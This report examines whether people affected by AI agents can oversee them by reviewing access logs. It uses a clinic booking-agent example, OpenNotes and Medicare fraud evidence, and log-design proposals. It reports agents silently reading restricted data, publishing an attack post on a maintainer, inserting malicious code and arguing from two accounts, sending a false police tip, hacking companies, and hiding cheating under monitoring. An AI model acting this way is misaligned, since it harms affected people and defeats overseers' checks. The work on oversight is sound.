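# Affected people reviewing access logs as a way to oversee AI agents

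## What affected people would review, and how this differs from expert audit

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as databases, browsers and email. It may read or change information about people who never asked for its help and may not know it exists. Checking on agents is mostly a job for expert auditors, meaning anyone who examines a system professionally for its operator, a regulator or the public, including the staff who run automated monitoring. Another possibility is to show the people concerned what the agent did with their data and let them object. Versions of this existed before AI agents, and most of the evidence on whether it works comes from them. The best known is Estonia's Data Tracker, which shows residents who has looked at their state records.

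### A clinic's booking agent

In an invented case, a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to fill the week's cancelled appointments. The agent searches the patient database, opens 400 records, messages some of the patients and fills every slot. It has a reason to open 370 of the records, because those patients are waiting for the kind of appointment that came free. The other 30 people are not waiting for any appointment, but the agent reads their records too, including consultation notes, and leaves them out of its closing summary. One of the 30 is a woman who moved to another town two years ago and has not been a patient since.

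| Who | What they can see | What they can tell about the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The receptionist | The agent's summary: all slots filled | Nothing. The task went well |
| The clinic | Every search, record and message, if it keeps the full log | That 400 is a lot of records for a few slots, if anyone counts |
| An expert auditor | The log and policies that the clinic hands over | 400 reads under one valid login and one stated purpose |
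| The former patient | Today, probably nothing. With her own log, one line | That she is not waiting for an appointment |

An auditor could find all 30 by comparing the log with the waiting list, provided the list is accurate and somebody thinks to make the comparison. An auditor who instead draws 20 of the 400 entries at random has about a one-in-five chance of missing all 30, and any that are drawn look just like the other entries. The former patient can spot the problem without the waiting list, but she sees only one entry out of 400. She therefore cannot tell whether the agent made this mistake once or 30 times, and she may suspect a prying member of staff when the cause was a badly built search.

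In tests, agents have fetched information they did not need. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested five models on clinical tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, that a model could finish without knowing who the patient was. A separate, restricted tool returned fictitious names, addresses and other identifiers that the researchers could search for in the model's answer. The whole study included 374,000 trials. Three of the models called the restricted tool in 11 to 38 percent of the trials that did not require it, including trials in which the instructions pushed the model to gather everything. Under the strictest privacy policy the rate fell to between 1.3 and 6.7 percent, but in 48 to 93 percent of those calls nothing in the final answer revealed the access. Claude Opus 4.8 never made an unneeded call, and GPT-5.5 made them only under the two weakest sets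 of instructions.

Under the strictest policy, plain requests led to no silent accesses. Those that remained all came from requests that told the agent to ignore its privacy rules or claimed without proof that its calls were approved. Lee and colleagues also used synthetic records and counted unneeded identifiers, not unneeded patients, so their rates can't be used to estimate how often a booking agent would open 30 extra files. The narrower finding that applies to the clinic is that a receptionist who checks only the agent's answer cannot know what it opened.

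### Users, deployers and the people affected

The receptionist is the agent's user, the person who gave it the task. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for what it does. All 400 patients are affected people, meaning anyone whose data the agent used or whose interests it affected. These groups can overlap, since the receptionist may also be a patient. But a promise of transparency to users covers the receptionist and can leave out all 400 patients.

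*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users, which in the example would probably be the clinic's software supplier. EU law calls the supplier the provider and the clinic the deployer. The difference matters in practice because the supplier and the clinic may each hold part of the record, and a patient who complains to the clinic may be asking about something that only the supplier logged.

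With an ordinary chatbot, the person affected is usually the person typing. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that agents can also affect other people, for example by emailing a stranger or changing somebody else's account. They read the EU's transparency duties as covering everyone whose rights or interests the agent affects, and they concede that finding and notifying them all is hard for a business whose agents have broad access. The former patient would be hard to notify because she has no login for the clinic's patient portal and the address on file is two years out of date.

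The former patient wants to know why the agent opened her record, while the clinic's auditor wants to know whether it stayed within policy. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that it can settle the questions they can legitimately ask in that role. Its worked case is a municipality's AI recruitment tool, about which a rejected candidate, a recruiter and an auditor each want to know different things. If the clinic's log holds a single purpose for the whole job, "fill cancelled appointments", neither the patient nor the auditor can get an answer, however well the clinic presents the log. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether the person would understand the answer, which is a major omission for patients.

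She should therefore see much less than the auditor does. The activity log is the full technical record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The access log is the part that records who or what used a given person's data, when, and for what stated purpose. The clinic cannot give her the whole activity log, because it also contains the other 399 patients' data. Logs of this kind may themselves count as personal data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025). An older scheme for police requests for data, described in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022), divides its log in the same way, letting auditors read every request and individuals read the requests about themselves.

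### From the act to its correction

For the former patient's one line to do any good, eight things have to happen in order.

1. A system records the read. An agent's actions may leave no trace outside the agent's own log, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), so it matters whether the patient database also writes an entry.
2. The system links the entry to her. A search that returns 50 patients can sit in a log as one query with no names attached.
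3. The clinic shows it to her. It can do so in reply to an access request, which is a formal demand for the data an organisation holds on a person and for information about its use. It can offer a standing view, a page or app where she can look at any time. Or it can send a notification whenever a new entry appears.
4. She looks. People who receive many notifications about harmless entries stop reading them, a decline known as alert fatigue.
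5. She recognises that something is wrong, which depends on the entry making sense to someone who has never heard of the agent.
6. She makes a report, a statement that the entry looks wrong. Some reports will be false alarms, about entries that turn out to be proper.
7. The clinic investigates, and for that it needs the activity log behind her line.
8. The clinic corrects the fault. That means changing the agent's search or permissions, dealing with any copies of her notes, and looking for the other 29.

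A break at any point stops her report from leading to a correction, but some breaks do more damage than others. If she never opens the app, 29 other people still might. If the database recorded nothing, or the clinic discards the complaints, all 30 chances of a correction are lost. This is one reason to worry about coverage, the share of actions, systems and people that the log reaches, before how attentive patients are. It is also a reason for pooling, which means combining many people's logs or reports to find patterns that no single log shows.

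*The Inverse Transparency Toolchain* (2023) presents software for the first three of the eight steps. It monitors and attributes uses of a person's data, stores the entries and displays them, but does not cover the remaining five steps. The underlying design, in *Trustworthy Transparency by Design* (2021), assumes that data can be opened only through tools that write to the log, which is a hard condition to meet for an agent with a browser and an email account.

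Investigation currently looks like a weak point. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites an industry survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. A clinic that can't do this might agree with the former patient's report and still not know whose instruction led the agent to open her file.

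Visible entries might also deter unnecessary access before anyone reads them. A nurse who knows that patients can see each access has a reason not to browse. An agent has no job to lose, so deterrence would have to work mainly through the people who set its permissions and would have to explain 30 unusual entries. A model might also open fewer records if its instructions mentioned that patients see the log. Lee and colleagues found that how strongly instructions restricted access made a large difference, but they did not test this warning.

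### Who sees agent logs, and who has asked to

Agent logs today stay mostly with the companies that run the agents and the tools. Chan and colleagues (2024) expected mainly investigators and researchers to read activity logs, to trace harms to their source and improve controls. In their account, a member of the public might report a financial scam to a regulator but would never see a log. The regulator would match the agent's identifier to a file on its makers and ask the deployer to investigate.

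Later work on incidents follows this pattern. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the information developers should keep about each tool an agent used and be ready to hand over on request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks for a record of the whole chain of execution so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sets out a procedure in which an investigating body receives an incident report, plants secret markers where the unknown agent will read them, and asks each vendor to search a narrow window of its own logs.

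The law is moving towards more recording, the first of the eight steps. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. An amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) delayed the start of the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. An agent that only books appointments may not be classed as high-risk.

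Guidance for developers now asks for screens on which users, such as a receptionist working with an agent, can inspect what the agent did on their behalf. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 45.8 percent of software practitioners asked for a clearer view of what an agent had accessed. *AudAgent* (2025) shows users a live diagram of an agent's data flows and checks those flows against privacy policies.

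People who are not auditors do catch agents misbehaving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 205 of them from the issue pages of the code-hosting site GitHub, and classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm. Patients can't be expected to do the same, because a programmer whose files vanish finds out without a log, while the former patient's record looks the same after the agent reads it.

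A few proposals from August 2026 extend beyond the user. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that clinics tell patients in plain language when an agent takes part in diagnosis or triage, and offer human review. Patients would learn that an agent was involved but would not get a list of what it opened. *Agentic AI* (2026) goes further on access and proposes that outside parties, including public bodies, be able to read agents' tool calls and data flows, partly so that an affected party has a record to support a challenge.

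The closest match is *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), which proposes giving an affected person a narrow view containing the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and the way to get it put right. Each action would carry an identifier, so that the former patient could dispute it without a login to the clinic's systems or a copy of the receptionist's request. Deployers would keep the evidence long enough for people to discover how they were affected. Shi and DiFranzo also coded 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, for what each made visible. Traces of the agent's actions were clear in 37, but a route for challenging an action was clear in only one, a general design for contestable AI with no running agent. One person did most of the coding, and the sample was hand-picked. The count also measures only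 what the field writes about, and a company can have a complaints route that it never describes.

Shi and DiFranzo also object that logs can become a substitute for accountability when they leave other people to find errors after it is too late to intervene. The clinic's 30 reads have already happened by the time anyone sees an entry, and a clinic could use the patients' log as an excuse to check less itself. Where a clinic can state in advance which records a task needs, it should block access to the rest. Lee and colleagues tested this approach on one model by adding a check before each call. The check was given the rule for which tasks needed identifiers, and it cut silent access from 3.7 percent of trials to almost none. Patients' review is useful for the cases that no rule covers.

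No published research paper appears to test the full channel with AI agents, from log entry to correction, although a company or hospital could have tried it without writing it up. Shi and DiFranzo's research agenda includes the missing interviews and complaint audits with people who did not delegate the task, to find out whether they receive notice, understand the summary of the action, find the responsible organisation and obtain a correction.

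## What affected people notice that expert auditors miss

There is no trial of the full channel to go by, so anyone deciding whether to build one has to predict what affected people are likely to notice and check that prediction against older systems in which people reviewed records about themselves.

### What they know and what they can't see

Affected people know some facts that logs don't record. The former patient in the clinic example knows that she moved away two years ago. If the waiting list still included her name by mistake, an auditor who compared the agent's reads with the list would accept the read of her record as proper, but she would know it wasn't. Other people know that they never ordered the goods on a bill, or that the staff member named in an entry is their ex-husband. An auditor can learn such facts by phoning a sample of the clinic's patients, but calls take more time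 than reading entries, and somebody first has to decide to make them.

A mistake can also affect many people, which makes it more likely that someone will report it. Suppose each of the 30 has a 5 percent chance of seeing the entry, recognising the mistake and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. At 1 percent each, it is still 26 percent. This assumes that the 30 succeed or fail independently, which they won't if the clinic words every entry in the same unhelpful way. If the agent wrongs only one person, the chance that she notices and reports it is still 5 percent.

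Affected people also have a stake in what the log shows. A patient whose consultation notes the agent read has a reason to keep asking about a bad entry after an auditor has passed it and moved on. But that stake can mislead them, and a patient already in dispute with the clinic may read malice into a routine lookup.

One objection to having affected people review access logs is that each person sees very little. If the agent offered later appointments to people from poorer districts, each of them would see an ordinary offer. Most people also lack the technical knowledge to judge an entry. For example, a patient is unlikely to know whether a check for drug interactions requires her home address. Some harm looks routine even to an attentive reader. The agent might open a waiting patient's record for a good reason, then paste her notes into a message to somebody else. Her entry in the access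 log would look exactly like those of the other 369 people on the waiting list.

Together, these arguments suggest that a person will catch an entry when it implies something about her own life that she can check from memory, and will let most others pass. For example, a patient who isn't waiting for an appointment can check the stated purpose "filling cancelled appointments" against what she knows, but no patient can do this for "routine data quality check".

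### Patients who read their doctors' notes

Some of the most detailed evidence on people checking their own records comes from medicine. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems that share doctors' visit notes with them, a practice called OpenNotes. In 2017 they invited 136,815 people who had logged into a patient portal in the previous year, and 29,656 replied. The analysis covers the 22,889 who had read at least one note in that year and answered the questions about errors.

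Of these readers, 4,830 (21.1 percent) said they had found a mistake other than a spelling error. Of those, 2,043 (42.3 percent) called the worst mistake they had found serious, including 480 who called it very serious. About 9 percent of everyone who had read a note therefore reported a serious mistake, including about 2 percent who reported a very serious one.

The researchers could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common concerned diagnoses (98) and medical history (85). An access log would not help with most of these, because it shows who used a record, not what it contains. Other descriptions are more like "I have no appointment there". In 24, the doctor had recorded a conversation or consent that the patient said never took place. Another 23 involved a different patient's information, including a plan to change someone's medication based on a stranger's lab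 results. Another 24 concerned physical examinations, some of which the patient said never happened. Together these are at most a fifth of the descriptions.

A professional who read only the note would have trouble telling that an examination it describes never happened. Bell and colleagues cite a separate study in which trained people posed as patients and made audio recordings of their visits. The researchers compared the recordings with the doctors' notes and found that some findings in the notes had no counterpart in the visit. False entries of this kind therefore exist, and the patient is well placed to catch them because they were in the room.

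The survey can't show how often patients were right. Bell and colleagues did not check the reported mistakes against the medical records or follow what happened to the patients, and they accept that some reports will reflect disagreements with a doctor. They also did not give the same notes to professional reviewers, and they say that systems for checking the accuracy of notes were almost nonexistent. The patients may therefore have found many errors that nobody else was looking for, which is a weaker result than finding errors that experts had looked for and missed.

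Differences in who reported mistakes also bear on the objection about technical knowledge. Among people who worked in health care, 30.9 percent had found a mistake, compared with 19.4 percent of everyone else. So had 25.6 percent of people with a master's degree or doctorate, compared with 12 percent of those with no more than a high school education. People in fair or poor health were nearly twice as likely as others to report a serious mistake, after adjusting for education, age and the number of notes read. This fits the argument that people look harder when they have a stake, though sicker patients' notes may simply contain more information that could be wrong.

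Smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8 percent) had noticed an error in their records. In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 (12.4 percent) had identified one. Patient privacy kept the researchers in that study from learning how many errors the records contained, so the share that patients missed is unknown.

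People are often unsure even about records of their own care. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 13.1 percent of readers did not know or were not sure whether they had found a mistake. One patient quoted in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* could not tell whether an appointment listed in the record was real, because no letter or email had confirmed it. A log entry showing that unfamiliar software read a file is likely to leave more people unsure.

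People who notice a problem do not always report it. In a Swedish national survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42 percent of those who had found an error or omission did nothing about it. The proportion was almost the same for patients with and without experience of mental health care.

Patients attend the visits that their notes describe, but they would not be present for most of the events in an access log. The OpenNotes figures therefore probably overstate how much patients would catch in a log of an agent's reads. They are a better guide to how much patients would catch if an agent wrote the notes.

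### Catheters that nobody ordered

Bills are a more direct test of the argument, since people usually know whether goods arrived. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sends its members statements listing what suppliers have billed in their names. In January 2024 Linda Hennis, a retired nurse near Chicago, saw on her statement that a company she had never heard of had received about $12,000 for sending her 2,000 urinary catheters. She had never needed or received any, according to a New York Times article quoted in Medtrade's *Fraud In The Catheter Space* (2024). Suppliers billed Medicare for catheters in the names of more than 450,000 people in 2023, up from about 50,000 in previous years.

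In Medtrade's *Media Shines Spotlight On Urinary Catheter Fraud*, officials describe about a dozen companies that billed using the personal information of both patients and doctors. A reviewer looking at one of these claims would have seen a genuine Medicare member and a genuine doctor. Hennis could tell something was wrong from the line on her statement alone, and her nursing experience had little to do with it.

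Experts also noticed the billing, but in a different way. The National Association of ACOs (NAACOS) represents groups of doctors and hospitals that are responsible for the cost of their Medicare patients' care. Its members reported the billing to federal officials in autumn 2023, according to the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). BenefitsPRO (2024), citing NAACOS's analysis, reported that seven suppliers went from billing for 14 patients to more than 400,000 in two years. That growth would have been hard to miss for anyone adding up claims by supplier, though no single statement could have shown it.

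Some members of the public seem to have noticed the false charges first. Market Realist's *How a Staggering Rise in Urinary Catheter Bills* (2024) describes angry calls from Medicare members to a shop called Pretty in Pink Boutique as early as August 2023. That shop was in Franklin, Tennessee, but the company of the same name on Hennis's statement was in Texas, so some callers may have recognised a false charge but, not knowing whom to tell, rung an unrelated business.

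How long Medicare kept paying is less clear. Officials put the alleged scheme at $3 billion and said the companies submitted bills for more than a year. NAACOS estimated $2 billion in wrongful billing over 2022 and 2023. Medicare's spending on this type of catheter rose from $153 million in 2021 to over $2 billion in 2023, according to the State of Indiana's *Intermittent Urinary Catheters* (2026). The head of Medicare's fraud unit told reporters that the agency sometimes withholds payments while it reviews suspicious claims, but would not say whether it had done so here. The companies may therefore have kept less than they billed.

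There is also no good count of how many people noticed. The natural source would be the Senior Medicare Patrol (SMP), a national programme that teaches Medicare members to check their statements and report suspected fraud. The SMP Resource Center's notice on the case, *Unwanted Catheters Billed to Medicare*, retells Hennis's story and repeats the figure of 450,000 people, but gives no total for reports. If only one in a thousand of those people had complained, there would have been 450 complaints. The billing probably lasted so long because complaints went to scattered places, or because the people who received them did not connect them or act, rather than because nobody noticed.

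In a later audit, *Medicare Improperly Paid Suppliers for Intermittent Urinary Catheters*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS-OIG) identified 15 items in a sample of claims that did not meet Medicare's requirements and recommended recovering $11,399 for them. It estimated that more medical reviews of such claims could have saved about $35 million. Someone who needs catheters and receives them cannot tell from her Medicare statement whether the supplier met the conditions for payment. HHS-OIG still asks Medicare members to check their statements for unauthorised charges, which suggests that it does not expect its own reviews to catch everything.

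The catheter case supports having an agent's access log state concrete events, such as "Agent ordered 2,000 catheters for you", because a vague entry like "agent processed your account" gives a person nothing to deny.

### Who noticed the agents of 2026

The people affected by the AI agent incidents of 2026 had no access log to check. They had to notice the agent's action itself, and only some of them were able to.

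In February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language, turned down a code change submitted by an AI agent. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published a long post attacking his character. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the agent also replied to the refusal with a link to the post, where Shambaugh would see it. Shambaugh noticed the attack within hours, and that same day he spent hours drafting a public answer.

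The agent's operator, who has stayed anonymous, was slower to react. They told Shambaugh that they had not read the post before it went out and that the agent had told them about the angry response. They left the agent running for another six days. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 percent that an operator directed it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an agent. In all three cases, Shambaugh objected before anyone responsible for the post stepped in.

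Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared. He had already identified the author as an agent, had experimented with similar software, and had the time and skill to reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. If the agent had emailed the same text to an employer, he would have learned of it only if the employer told him or if he could read a log that listed messages about him.

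In another case, in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test when an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the code and posted a warning. The agent replied from two accounts it controlled, saying he was mistaken. Demir told Reuters that these arguments made him second-guess himself (Carrier Management, 2026). He asked a chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his warning, and the project's creator rejected the code.

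Demir was right about the code, but he thought the sender he was arguing with was human until AISI contacted him. The former patient would make the same kind of mistake if she blamed a prying member of staff for something an AI agent did.

AISI's own security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agent's activity had begun on 25 July. Demir's warning came the same week, but the published accounts do not give the day, so either he or AISI may have been first. The larger difference is that AISI held the full logs and could see more than Demir, who found one attempt. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test with automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. It then had to tell the other people and organisations that an agent had targeted them.

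The Philadelphia police did not notice a false tip from an AI agent until the company behind it told them. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. The form indicated that the sender might know something about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip had never reached a detective. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam.

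Anthropic was also slow, discovering the tip more than two months after the model sent it, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which relies on other outlets' reporting. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the police criticised the delay. The website had held the tip all along, but the police had no sign that software had sent it. The murder victim's relatives had the strongest stake in the matter but could not see the tip records.

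The tip was one of several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal and says the company notified each government agency involved. It does not name the organisations in its examples, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether any of them noticed something first.

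Break-ins by AI agents give mixed evidence on whether affected parties notice what auditors miss. In July Anthropic disclosed that models under test had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) described the intrusions as undetected. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), but it began that review only after OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had noticed that attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel a set of login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled because of the attack, as Willison recounts. Hugging Face has technical staff, though, and most patients do not.

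These cases are too few to give a detection rate, and the sample is skewed. Affected people can publicize the incidents they notice, developers choose whether to disclose the ones they find, and incidents nobody noticed are missing. Most of the cases also arose in tests, where somebody was keeping detailed logs. An ordinary deployer may keep fewer logs and read them less.

With those limits, the cases fit the prediction fairly well. Shambaugh and Demir each encountered an action that was visible and out of place, and both had technical experience. When the action looked like ordinary traffic or an ordinary form, it was mostly the people who held the logs who discovered it. An access log could show a patient that an agent had read her record, but the entry would still need to contain something she could recognise as wrong.

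### Which misbehaviour suits the channel

The comparison below assumes that the affected person has an access log with a specific purpose in each entry, and that the auditor has the full activity log and time to use it. An auditor may still be the first to find a problem that the affected person is better placed to notice. In Estonia, an official reviewer caught at least one improper use of a kind that residents can look for themselves.

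| Kind of misbehaviour | Better placed to see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the record of someone outside its task | Affected person | She knows she has no appointment or order. The auditor relies on lists that may be out of date |
| A member of staff uses the agent to look up someone they know | Affected person, if the entry names the member of staff | She recognises the name. To an auditor the login and purpose look valid |
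| The agent records a visit, delivery or consent that never happened | Affected person | She can deny the event from memory. The false record may be perfectly consistent |
| The agent mixes up two people's data | Affected person, if she can see the contents | A stranger's details stand out to her. An access log alone would not show them |
| The agent makes a false statement about someone | Affected person if it reaches her, otherwise the auditor | She knows the facts, but a private message may appear only in the activity log |
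| The agent reads more of a record than a proper task needs | Expert auditor | The person expects an entry, and judging the excess takes knowledge of the task |
| The agent copies data elsewhere after a proper read | Expert auditor | Her entry looks normal. The activity log can show where the data went |
| The agent repeats one fault across many people | Expert auditor | Only totals show the scale, although one person's report can start the search |
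| The agent treats one group worse than another | Expert auditor with pooled data | Each person sees only her own result |
| The agent sends a plausible false form to a busy organisation | Expert auditor working for the deployer | The recipient sees one form among many and may not know that software sent it |
| The agent tampers with code or breaks into a system | Expert auditor, or an outsider with technical skill | Most people could not recognise the signs |
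| The agent acts where no log records it | Security staff who monitor network traffic | The affected person has no entry to read |

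## Recording what an agent did, to whom, in a form that can be trusted

A patient can check a log entry against memory only if the entry states a specific purpose. On its own, an agent leaves only a trace of its tool calls, the commands it sends to other software. The deployer has to turn that trace into entries that state whom each action affected and its purpose, and give those people some reason to believe the entries are complete and true.

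### One run of the clinic agent

The booking agent's run might leave a trace like this one, cut down to three lines. The former patient's record number is 2218.

```
08:41:07  run 5f21  search_waiting_list(type="skin", status="any")  -> 400 ids
08:41:09  run 5f21  get_record(id=2218, sections="all")             -> ok
08:52:30  run 5f21  send_message(id=2217, template="slot_offer")    -> delivered
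```

The fault is in the search. The agent asked for waiting-list entries of any status, so the results included 30 people whose entries the clinic had already closed. The former patient could hardly work that out from the trace. She needs something more like this:

| Field | What she reads | Where the clinic gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 October 2026, 8:41 am | The patient database |
| System | Patient records | The patient database |
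| Agent and deployer | Booking assistant (AI software), run by Hillside Clinic | The agent's own login, matched to a register of agents |
| On whose instruction | Reception desk, which asked it to fill this week's cancelled appointments | The session in which the receptionist gave the task |
| Data | Contact details, appointment history, consultation notes | A list that translates database sections into plain words |
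| Action | Read your record and changed nothing | The patient database |
| Stated purpose | To see whether to offer you a cancelled skin appointment. Your current place on the waiting list: none found | A fixed sentence, completed from the waiting list |
| Result | Sent you no message and booked nothing | The message and booking systems |
| Contact | To question this entry, quote 5f21-2218 by phone or web form. You need no login | The clinic |

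Most of this comes from outside the agent's trace. The trace doesn't record a purpose, and the receptionist gave only one purpose for the whole job. Filling in a fixed sentence from the waiting list gives each patient a claim she can confirm or deny. The clinic can also see, before any patient looks, that 30 of the sentences end in "none found". Staff should investigate those at once, without waiting for complaints. Patients are then most useful for catching errors in the waiting list itself.

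What goes in the instructions field depends on how the agent logs in. If it uses the receptionist's account, the database will record that the receptionist read the consultation notes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative called "on-behalf-of" delegation in guidance on agents published with the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The agent has its own credentials, which prove what it is, who authorised it and what it may do. Even then, the log entry should record the task separately from the read, because the receptionist asked for appointment slots to be filled and did not ask anyone to open the former patient's notes.

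Whether to name individual staff is harder to decide. A name can show a patient that her ex-husband opened her record, which a role such as "reception desk" would not reveal. In 2011 the US health department proposed letting patients get the names of everyone who had opened their electronic records. But names also expose staff to patients' anger over reads that an agent chose to make. One compromise is to show only the role for reads that the agent selected, and the name when a member of staff told the agent to look up a particular person.

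Log formats designed for agents tend to focus on the work rather than the people it affects. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for agents that write software. The session log must identify the session, the software running the agent and the time of each event, and the signed statement must name an accountable owner. The format also has a field for affected entities, with a code change as its example. A clinic could put patient numbers there, but the field is optional.

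### Linking an action to a person

The call that opened record 2218 names a single patient. If the clinic instead lets the agent write its own database queries, the log may hold only the text of each query. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) point out in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that it is difficult to work out from that text which records a query touched. Running the query again a month later won't settle which records those were, because the data will have changed. The database therefore has to save the record numbers when it returns the records.

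Some queries return only a total, such as the number of people waiting. The database may scan every patient's row to produce it, but the agent learns almost nothing about anyone. A reasonable rule would give patients a log entry only when their own details reach the agent, but it would need an exception for narrow totals. A query that counts the HIV-positive patients on one street can reveal a diagnosis if the answer is one.

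Free text is worse. The former patient's consultation notes might mention her sister's breast cancer, and the sister may not be a patient of the clinic. Software can search notes for names, but it will miss "her sister", leaving the sister without an entry. It may also match "Anna Berg" to the wrong Anna Berg, in which case the log itself could disclose one person's medical details to another. A cautious clinic would create entries only where the text contains a reliable identifier, and would tell everyone that the log doesn't cover passing mentions in other people's notes.

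An agent can also use data long after reading it. A language model works from its context, the text currently available to it, which includes the results of earlier tool calls. If the agent opens the former patient's notes at 8:41 and uses a detail from them in a message at 11:20, the database records only the first event. The clinic could tag each later action with the patient numbers of everyone whose data is in the context. But if the agent sent 60 messages with all 400 records in its context, this would produce 24,000 entries, most of them about data that wasn't used in the message.

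A better design is to start a fresh context for each patient, so that the agent doesn't have one person's notes when it writes to another. This takes more computing and doesn't suit tasks that require comparing patients. It also fails if the agent keeps a separate memory file between runs. Chan and colleagues note that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents where one continues another's work, so reads from and writes to a memory file need their own log entries.

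The trail gets harder to follow when the work leaves the clinic. The booking agent might pass a list of patients to a messaging company's agent, which passes some of the texts to a translation service. According to Chan and colleagues, a tool's provider normally sees only what concerns its own service, whereas the deployer can see all of its agent's inputs and outputs. A shared run number would let the companies join their records. Kainan and Hershman's format has a field for recording which session started the current one, but that field is also optional. Bengio and colleagues give the job of keeping the trail coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work among agents. When each company runs its own layer, no single operator is responsible for the whole trail.

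The patient should not have to trace this chain herself. The clinic can list the companies that received her data and remain her contact for all of them, as long as its contracts require them to send back their log entries. The agents' technical names can be hidden from her and looked up through the reference number. Some agents exist only temporarily, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so their names would mean little to a patient.

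Inferences may leave no database entry. If an agent guesses from a patient's name and postcode, both already in its context, that he is likely to miss appointments, and moves him down the waiting list, no system records a read. Some agents write out their reasoning, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* treats that text as valuable evidence about causes. It also cites an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led the model to hide the behaviour. Investigators can therefore use the reasoning as a clue, but it is a poor basis for the entry a patient sees. It is safer to log the decision: "The assistant ranked you 214th of 370 for this appointment." This entry doesn't show the patient the agent's guess, but he can ask why he ranks below people who joined the list after him.

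### Matching each access to a recorded reason

The "none found" in the former patient's entry is a small version of explanation-based auditing, which Fabbri and LeFevre developed for hospitals. They started from the problem that a list of names means little to patients, who may know their doctor but not the radiologist who read their X-ray. Typing a reason for every access would be a heavy burden on staff. Citing the rule that permitted the access would help little, since hospitals usually permit far more accesses than anyone needs.

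They therefore looked for reasons in the hospital's other records. They defined an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the person who opened the record. For example, "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave" explains why Dr. Dave opened Alice's record. An appointment with a different doctor would explain it only if another record showed that the two doctors work together. Each kind of explanation is a template, a database query that can explain thousands of accesses and fill in a plain sentence about each.

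The test used one week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Simple templates, covering appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same user, explained 90 percent of all accesses. An algorithm also grouped users who appeared to work together, based on whose records they opened. Adding these groups raised the share explained to over 94 percent on the day used for testing.

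That headline figure is high largely because most accesses were by someone who had opened the same record before, and the method counted the earlier access as a reason for the later one. The templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 percent of first accesses. The main cause was missing data, since hospitals book appointments with a doctor and not with the nurses who assist. The longer templates explained 73 percent of first accesses once laboratory, medication and radiology orders and the inferred groups were added.

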